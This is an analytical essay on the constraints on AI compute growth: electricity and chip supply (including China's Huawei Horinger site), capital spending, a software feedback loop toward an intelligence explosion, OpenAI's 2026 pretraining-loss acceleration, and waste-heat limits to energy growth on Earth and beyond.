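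A gigawatt for 100 days is therefore enough for a run about five times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. With the same chips, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 40 GW. If the chips' energy efficiency improves by 26% to 40% a year until 2030, the requirement falls to between 10 and 16 GW. If the run also lasts 300 days, it falls to between 3.5 and 5 GW. The last range almost exactly matches the EPRI forecast, but most of the inputs also come from Epoch, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

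Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt drawn. At that price, a site for the 2030 run would cost between $110 billion and $500 billion.

### Data-centre electricity

The IEA estimates that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and slightly more than Japan uses today. Their average power demand would rise from 55 GW to 108 GW. The growth is geographically concentrated, and data centres account for almost half of the expected increase in US electricity demand.

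The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. Their use grew 50% in 2025, and another five years at that rate would multiply it 7.6 times. The IEA considers such fast growth less likely before 2030 because of shortages along the supply chain, but sees more room for growth after that, once manufacturers have expanded.

In a newer report, from November 2026, the IEA also projects that demand will double by 2030. The agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026).

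Plans are a poor guide to what developers will build. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, but the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to be running by 2030. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building.

### China has the power but lacks the chips

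Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They first identified the cooling units in satellite images, because a building's cooling capacity limits how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW. Three of them seemed to be running, judging by clues such as vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans were turning.

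Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that there were 113,000 chips with the combined compute of 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, and even its upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2. The table combines their result with the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and the August figures for Colossus 2.

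| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| H100-equivalents at the end of Epoch's projection | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

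Colossus 2 has almost 14 times the compute but uses 5.6 times the power, so it gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found the same 2.5-fold difference in efficiency between a Huawei system of 384 chips and NVIDIA's equivalent. SemiAnalysis does not think the lower efficiency holds China back much, because the country has ample electricity and is short only of silicon.

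Several facts support that view. Only about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger district are reportedly in use, although slow installation or weak local demand could also explain this. In September 2026 Huawei postponed global sales of its AI chips because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on Huawei's output (TechNode, 2026).

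US export controls limit which chips and factory equipment China can buy, and memory is the tightest constraint on its production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a gap that should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then NVIDIA will get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as NVIDIA.

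### Whether power or chips set the pace

In the United States the answer is less clear. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* presents the common view that companies can now buy all the chips they can pay for, and that energy is the real constraint. Epoch took a similar position in April 2025. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch projected that the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. It thought the industry could probably provide the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses close to that much power.

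By December 2025, several Epoch AI researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed. Prices support their view, because electricity adds only about a tenth to the cost of an H100. Doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by 9%, so AI companies can afford unusually expensive electricity if it arrives sooner. Colossus 2, which started in an existing building, reached 946 MW within 16 months of the first land clearing, partly by running gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. By comparison, the average wait for standard grid equipment is about two and a half years.

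On-site gas plants may work for one company, but the IEA doubts they will be a faster route to power for the whole industry now that turbines are scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. A site that relies on its own gas plant also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand.

The memory shortage suggests that chip supply currently limits the world's total AI computing capacity, while power determines where and how soon companies can install chips. If power were the only limit, unused chips would pile up and chipmakers would have little reason to compete for memory. This inference is tentative because Epoch's sales data count chips shipped rather than chips in use, so they would not show a growing stock of idle chips. Power could also become the main limit in 2028 if memory factories catch up before the grid does.

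### When money becomes the limit

All of these links expand faster when companies spend more. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects a 75% increase in 2026. That would bring the total to over $700 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's roughly $120 trillion annual output. The companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds alone, so the pace of expansion now depends partly on whether lenders and shareholders expect a return.

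If this spending kept growing 75% a year while world output grew 5% in money terms, it would pass 1% of output in 2028, 4% in 2030 and 20% in 2033. The world's total investment, including housing, roads and factories, is about a quarter of its output. Spending on AI therefore has to stop growing faster than the economy by about 2033, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

Growth in AI compute will probably slow before 2030. Epoch AI's article on lead times argues that investors will not commit trillions at once while returns are uncertain. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see what it earns before funding the next. Each step takes longer to build than the last, so investors will also wait longer to see the returns. Epoch's best guess was that one company would first have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, whereas the existing trend pointed to 2030.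 An economic model called GATE instead implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch considers that prediction dubious.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's budget. Its spending on compute grew 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion, as Epoch AI reports. The major model providers also reported a fivefold increase in revenue in a year, according to the IEA, which is fast enough to encourage investors. But the IEA's November report puts spending at $4 trillion by 2030, according to Morales. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $800 billion a year, barely more than the five companies' investment in 2026.

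Compute would keep growing after spending levelled off, because each dollar buys more of it every year. Sales of compute are growing 2.5-fold a year while investment grows 1.75-fold, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. This figure is rough because part of the investment goes to things other than chips. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, compute sales would grow about 1.5-fold a year and double every 20 months instead of every nine.

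## Whether better software can make up for scarce hardware

Halving the number of operations a program needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, but requires no extra memory, transformers or gas turbines. AI researchers therefore often measure progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains in software efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that better software cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added roughly another threefold gain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites gains in training software of three- to sixfold a year and estimates that effective compute as a whole grows about tenfold a year.

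*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that growth in compute has improved language models more than better algorithms have. But software progress would not have to speed up much to offset a moderate shortage of chips. If spending on AI levels off, growth in compute sales could slow from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. To keep effective compute growing as before, software efficiency would then have to improve fivefold a year instead of threefold, or about one and a half times as fast as it does now.

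### The software feedback loop

AI could supply that extra speed itself. Forethought uses the term software feedback loop for AI that develops better AI software, including training algorithms, artificial training data and ways of using more computation to answer a question. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and they find a way to halve the computation each copy needs. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

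If AI could keep improving its own software, most of today's bottlenecks on AI would matter less. The memory shortage, the wait for grid equipment and the years needed to build a chip factory all limit the number of chips, but better software would let each existing chip do more. Producing physical goods would still take factories and robots.

### Room for improvement

Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, and that more efficient chips could raise it by about 6.5. The software estimate starts from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, which Forethought puts at 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 operations per second for about thirty years. In March 2025, when OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6, Forethought assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that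 training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a brain to learn, which leaves room for software to improve by five orders of magnitude.

Forethought then adds four to ten more orders of magnitude, because it thinks better learners than the brain are possible. People spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Evolution searched blindly, under biological constraints that computers do not have. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

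This last addition is the weakest step, and it makes up more than half of the total. Forethought's reasons make it plausible that something could learn more efficiently than a brain, but they are as consistent with a tenfold advantage as with a ten-billionfold one. The first step is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many chip operations match one operation in a brain.

Forethought's figure for GPT-6 was also too high. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about a hundredth of what Forethought assumed, so the gap to human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. Forethought's method then gives a total of 7 to 13 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, with a midpoint of 10. If software efficiency kept improving threefold a year, it would use up three orders of magnitude in about six years and ten in about 21 years. The limit to software is therefore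 unlikely to matter this decade, unless the loop makes progress much faster.

### Whether the loop speeds up or runs down

Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the loop could also lose momentum. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the outcome depends on one number:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

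If efficiency doubles every time research input doubles, r is 1. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input grows in proportion to software efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from today's pace, with efficiency tripling each year, and ignores any need for more chips.

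| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First tenfold gain | Trillionfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.8 years | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.1 years | 25 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.6 years | 3,400 years |

After one year, software would be about 3 to 3.5 times as efficient in every row, so it would be hard to tell which row applied. After two years, r = 2 would be unmistakable, but the gains in the other three rows would still range only from about 6-fold to 13-fold. As with the S-curve, it would be hard to predict later progress from early measurements.

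### Research needs experiments

The main objection to the software loop is that research needs experiments, which need compute. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers train models with and without it and compare the results. If the stock of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers reduces the capacity for such tests, because these AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments.

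How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists often use a formula in which σ stays constant. Applied to AI research, it gives the pace of progress Y from compute C and research labour L:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

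In this example, C, L and Y all equal 1 today, and both inputs have equal weight, so a = ½. The number of researchers then increases tenfold while compute stays the same.

If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3. Research goes 4.3 times as fast because the extra researchers find ways to manage with fewer experiments each. If substitution is hard, with σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8. Research goes only 1.8 times as fast because most of the new researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

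| σ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise the pace above a certain ceiling. With equal weights the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. A modest error in estimating σ can therefore change the forecast from a slight speed-up to an enormous one.

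Even in the bottom row, having ten times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8, more than the 1.5 needed to offset the slowdown in chip sales. The objection therefore counts strongly against an explosion in software progress, but only weakly against software making up for a moderate shortage of chips, at least until improvements become much harder to find.

Experience so far shows that multiplying one input raises output by a smaller factor. Anthropic reported that its staff add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa infers from this that coding agents make individual researchers there more than twice as productive.

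### How large the experiments have to be

The most direct attempt to measure σ in AI research is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Whitfill and Wu (2025). They fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, σ was above 1, which means compute and researchers were substitutes. In the second version, which accounted for the growth of state-of-the-art models, σ was below 1, which means they were complements.

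The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. If tests on small models are enough, every gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run more of them, and a fixed stock of hardware becomes less of a limit. But if each test has to use, say, 1% of the compute of a leading training run, a company that devotes a fixed share of its chips to research can run only a fixed number of tests, however good its software. Better researchers could still choose their experiments more carefully and stop failing ones sooner.

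Some software improvements make a big difference only in large models. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers: a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Companies have measured their software progress while their training runs were growing, so they may have overestimated what software could achieve with fixed compute. That would make estimates of r too high.

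Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He uses another invented example to show how to correct for it. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should retrain the new model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller version, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

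Even this correction could change the outcome. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, it falls by about a quarter in this example, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Measuring more often would shrink the error, but even a small error could still matter if r is close to 1.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured software progress at small scale. They trained models using different combinations of public methods and data collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

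This is well below the usual threefold estimate, as expected if many improvements help mainly at large scale. But the experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and could not include the companies' secret methods. Patel and Han also argue that work on model design did more to make large amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping huge training runs stable, than to reduce the compute needed. Such work would be much less useful if compute stopped growing.

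The gains from data are more encouraging for the software loop. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. But the internet is not growing fast enough to keep supplying enough new text, and Patel and Han did not test how well artificial data can replace it.

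### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that could show whether such a loop has begun. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For every token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

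loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och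 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the acceleration is between four- and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

Some of the break could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If its figures do not correct for this, progress before 2026 may look slower than it was, but the change came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026. The sample also consists only of code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss without making the models better at anything else.

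If the acceleration is real, it could still have an ordinary cause. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of compute available. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the fast progress of 2026 partly made up for earlier delays, the average over the whole four years is a better guide. That average, calculated from the two fitted lines, is about 0.05 a year, twice the earlier rate.

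OpenAI's published chart plots loss against time, over a period when its training runs were growing, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better software and how much from more compute. Training a model with ten times the compute lowers the loss by about as much as making the training methods ten times as efficient. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would show how much loss fell at a given level of compute.

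Even with that information, nobody could tell how much of the software progress came from AI and how much from people. METR (2026) points out that, for capability measures in general, working out how much progress is due to AI research also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and training compute. AI did a growing share of the research at leading companies in 2026, so the acceleration fits a software loop, but it also fits gw's explanation.

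Pretraining loss also does not capture much of the progress in software. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

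According to Techkoll, neither this index nor METR's own shows an acceleration that matches the break in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, and that getting better at this can raise test scores even when the loss barely changes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The sevenfold figure therefore describes how fast one company's models improved at predicting code, and progress in AI capabilities as a whole has not sped up nearly as much.

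## How long energy use can keep growing

Better software and more efficient chips let AI companies do more with each joule, but efficiency gains have not stopped the world's total energy use from growing. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate that annual use rose thirtyfold, from about 6,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 1800 to about 180,000 in 2022. The 2022 figure equals an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

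### From 2.3% a year to boiling point

Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated how hot the Earth would become if energy use kept growing 2.3% a year. The calculation starts from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, under which a surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre. T is in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is the constant 5.67 × 10^-8.

Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. The Earth reflects 29% of it, and the planet's surface is four times as large as the disc, so the average square metre absorbs 240 watts. The temperature is stable when the Earth radiates as much heat as it receives:

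σT⁴ = 240 + Q

Q is the waste heat from human energy use, about 0.04 watts per square metre today. Without it, the equation gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases add about 33 degrees, which brings the surface to its actual average of 288 K, or 15 °C.

If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat would raise Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, 373 K, in about 410 years. Subtracting the 33 degrees of greenhouse warming leaves 340 K, and a planet at 340 K radiates 758 watts per square metre. The Sun supplies 240 of those watts, so waste heat would have to supply the other 518, about 13,000 times as much as now.

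A new energy source would not remove the limit, which applies to any energy people use on Earth. In Murphy's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue based on a dinner conversation, an economist asks whether technology could beam the heat away. Murphy answers that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, and machines can convert only a little low-grade waste heat into that form.

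Murphy did this calculation to show that growth in energy use at the historical rate has to end within a few centuries. He does not expect the Earth to boil. Growth has already weakened over the past fifty years, and he thinks energy use could peak within decades.

### The first degree of warming

At present, waste heat has little effect on the climate. Balbi and Lingam compare its 0.04 watts per square metre with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, and the Environmental Change Institute's *Hidden heat* attributes about 3% of the current rate of warming to it. To find out when it would start to matter, one can use Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming it causes:

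ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present temperature (288 K), S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share the Earth reflects (0.3). For small changes, the formula is close to T₀Q / ((1 − A)S). One degree of warming therefore takes 952/288, or 3.3 watts per square metre, about 80 times today's waste heat. The table also applies the formula to higher temperatures.

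| Warming from waste heat alone | Likely effect | Energy use, compared with today | Years at 2.3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 °C | Adds to greenhouse warming | 80 times | 190 |
| 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 500 times | 270 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people | 1,100 times | 300 |
| 42 °C | Earth starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 360 |
| 85 °C | Surface water boils | 11,000 times | 400 |

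Almost half of the four centuries would pass before the first degree, and the last 73 degrees would take only about one century.

The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam compared it with simulations of the United States and western Europe at a waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If the whole planet also responded that much more strongly, warming would reach 1 °C at 55 to 70 times today's energy use, only 10 to 20 years sooner than under the formula.

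Some regions would warm earlier because people use most of their energy in a small part of the world. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that energy released in cities will warm the surface by 0.4 to 0.9 °C at continental scales by 2100.

The growth rate matters far more than any of these corrections. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) estimates that if energy use grew 2% a year, waste heat would warm the Earth by 12 °C by 2370. If it grew 7% a year, the same warming would occur by about 2120.

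### Why solar power adds less heat

Coal, uranium and fusion fuel hold energy that would have stayed locked up if nobody had used it, so all the heat they release is new. Sunlight warms the Earth anyway. A solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it, but the ground under the panel would have absorbed most of that light in any case. The only extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam express it as

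extra heat = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where P is the power the panel absorbs and Aₛ is the share of light it reflects. A perfectly black panel on ground that reflects 30% adds 0.3 units of heat for every unit it absorbs. Where the ground is as dark as the panel, it adds none.

This advantage is smaller for real panels, because they convert only about 20% of the light into electricity. At that efficiency, the black panel adds 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. A typical coal plant adds twice as much. According to Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, it releases two units of heat at the plant for every unit of electricity it sends out, and the electricity itself becomes a third unit of heat. Curtis and Lugauer consider nuclear plants no better, and a fusion plant that drove a steam turbine would have the same problem.

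The Earth receives about 173,000 TW of sunlight, more than 8,000 times present energy use. But collecting all of it would overheat the planet. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering the whole Earth with panels that reflect nothing would warm it by about 27 °C.

### What happens at 15% a year

AI could bring these limits much closer, according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They use the usual time-to-limit formula in the form

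t = k/r

where r is the growth rate and k is, for most of the limits, the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present energy use. The table uses their values of k, two of which change slightly with the growth rate.

| Limit | k | Years at 3% a year | Years at 15% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 333 | 67 |
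| Fusion has used all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans | 20.4–22.0 | 680 | 147 |
| All the Sun's output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to other stars would have to outrun light | 35.5–40.3 | 1,343 | 237 |

Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved into space, and the paper calls solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI-driven growth continues. The authors give all their inputs, so readers can check the 67-year figure.

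The value of k is slightly too high, because 10.0 follows only if the Earth starts at 255 K, its temperature without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual 288 K gives 9.3, or 62 years.

A bigger problem is that the paper applies the growth rate of one small industry to the energy use of the whole world. The 15% is the recent annual growth in data-centre demand, but the calculation starts from 633 exajoules a year, which is all the energy people use. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 0.3% of that total. At 15% a year, they would take 39 years to reach the world's present energy use, so the surface would boil after about 106 years rather than 67. AI alone would take longer. In early 2025 Forethought estimated that AI used 10–20% of data-centre electricity, and starting from that share adds 11 to 15 years.

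*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, rightly objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it boiled, but wrongly takes data centres alone as the starting point. From that smaller starting point, growth of 15% a year would cause the first degree of warming after about 69 years. A child born now could live to see that warming, but not if growth were 2.3% a year.

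Such growth may not last that long. The International Energy Agency's projection to 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year, so 15% is reasonable for this decade. But Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, including rising electricity prices and more efficient hardware. Energy demand from AI chips is growing even faster for now, and if it kept growing at its present pace, it would warm the Earth by a degree in under twenty years. But unless the world economy grew far faster, a lack of money would stop this growth by about 2033, long before heat became the limit.

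### Whether the economy can grow without more energy

Economists generally accept that energy use on Earth has a limit. Many deny that this limits economic output, because output measures the value of what people buy, and value can rise without more energy. World output has grown about 3% a year and energy use about 2%, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen about 1% a year.

Murphy replies that efficiency gains run out, using lighting as an example. LEDs give about ten times as much light per watt as incandescent bulbs, but no source of white light can be more than about three times as efficient as an LED. If lighting keeps improving tenfold per century, it will reach that limit before 2100. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and Murphy expects most other uses of energy to improve by much less than a factor of ten.

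*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) argues that it is a category error to infer a limit on economic output from the physical limit on how much light a watt can produce, because output depends on what people will pay for. A new pill that prevents dementia would add a great deal of value but need hardly any extra energy.

Murphy also argues from prices that economic growth would eventually stop if energy use stopped growing. If energy use levelled off when half of the economy depended on physical resources, and total output kept rising 2.3% a year, that share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would be almost free, which he thinks impossible for scarce things that everyone needs. In the dialogue, the economist agrees that energy's share could not fall below about 1% of output, and Murphy concludes that real growth would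 stop at that point.

The economist Noah Smith answered on his blog, Noahpinion, that air is also finite and essential, yet it is free and nobody monopolizes it. The analogy is weak, because there is enough air for everyone, while energy would be scarce once its use reached the ceiling.

Even if energy's share does have a floor, Murphy's conclusion still does not follow. A household that earns $100,000 might spend $1,000 on energy. If its income and the price of energy both double, the same energy costs $2,000, which is still 1% of its income. It now has $198,000 for everything else instead of $99,000, so it is much richer, provided other prices have not risen. Energy has become more expensive relative to other goods, as land does in a growing city, and that is different from general inflation.

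The dispute is then about how much more value people can get from the same energy, and how quickly. Murphy concedes that life could keep improving with constant energy use, but he calls this "development" and doubts that it could continue at 2% a year. Smith replies that economists have always called such improvement growth. He adds that no economist plans for the next 400 years. That is a fair answer if energy use grows 2.3% a year, but a poor one at 15%, because the limits would arrive much sooner.

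Abbot and Malani tried to put both sides into one framework. It begins with an identity:

growth in energy use = growth in population + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew 2.07% a year. Population grew 1.54% a year and income per person grew 1.73%, while energy used per unit of income fell 1.2%. If population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would grow only 0.53% a year, and waste heat would take roughly 1,500 to 2,000 years to make the Earth uninhabitable. If growth in income per person also slowed to 1.2%, energy use would not grow at all.

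These results assume that productivity keeps improving at its past rate. A second model instead lets new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, at a rate set by the parameter β.

| Productivity growth | Time until waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable |
| --- | --- |
| β = 2.5, a median across industries | under 100 years |
| β = 1.1 | under 200 years |
| Continues at its past rate | about 300 years |
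| β = 1 | over 1,000 years |
| β = 0.9 | never |

Estimates of β range from 0.9 to 7.2, so the model cannot determine which case applies. The model is also extremely sensitive, partly because Abbot and Malani assume that output keeps growing at its past rate whatever happens to productivity, with extra energy making up any shortfall. Energy accounts for only 2% of production costs in the model, so making up a 1% shortfall in productivity takes about 65% more energy. People would probably accept slower growth before buying that much. The result of under 100 years is therefore a poor guide to when heat would become a problem, though the model shows that the timing depends heavily on the pace of innovation.

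Curtis and Lugauer instead model an economy that heat damage slows. Long-run growth falls to the rate at which the economy reduces the heat it releases per unit of output, which they put at 0.4% a year based on the period since 1970. Output per person is less than 1% lower in 2100 than it would be without heat damage, but 67% lower in 2300. If heat per unit of output fell 2% a year, slightly faster than technology improves in the model, there would be no damage. They hold saving and the pace of innovation constant, but acknowledge that people would probably invest more in reducing heat as the damage grew.

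### Energy beyond the Earth

All these calculations assume that people use the energy on Earth. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, found that an economy growing 2% a year would warm the Earth by 7 °C within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power. They concluded that further growth would have to take place in space.

Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, and that AI's share of electricity could rise about 100-fold from its level in early 2025. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy. The 3,000-fold figure is very optimistic, since it amounts to about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Today's 20%-efficient panels could not supply that much even if they covered all the land and oceans. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap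 Power* estimates that thin, cheap panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, about 300 times present energy use.

Space offers far more energy. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and Forethought estimates that collectors around the Sun could capture about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, which would take 900 years at 2.3% a year or about 140 years at 15%. People would have to use the energy in space, because sending it to Earth would add heat, just as fusion does.

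### Data centres in orbit

Some companies already want to move computing into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX applied in early 2026 for US approval to launch a constellation of AI data centres. SpaceX gave progress towards a civilisation that uses the full output of its star as a main reason. LoneStar Data Holdings also plans to put computing in space.

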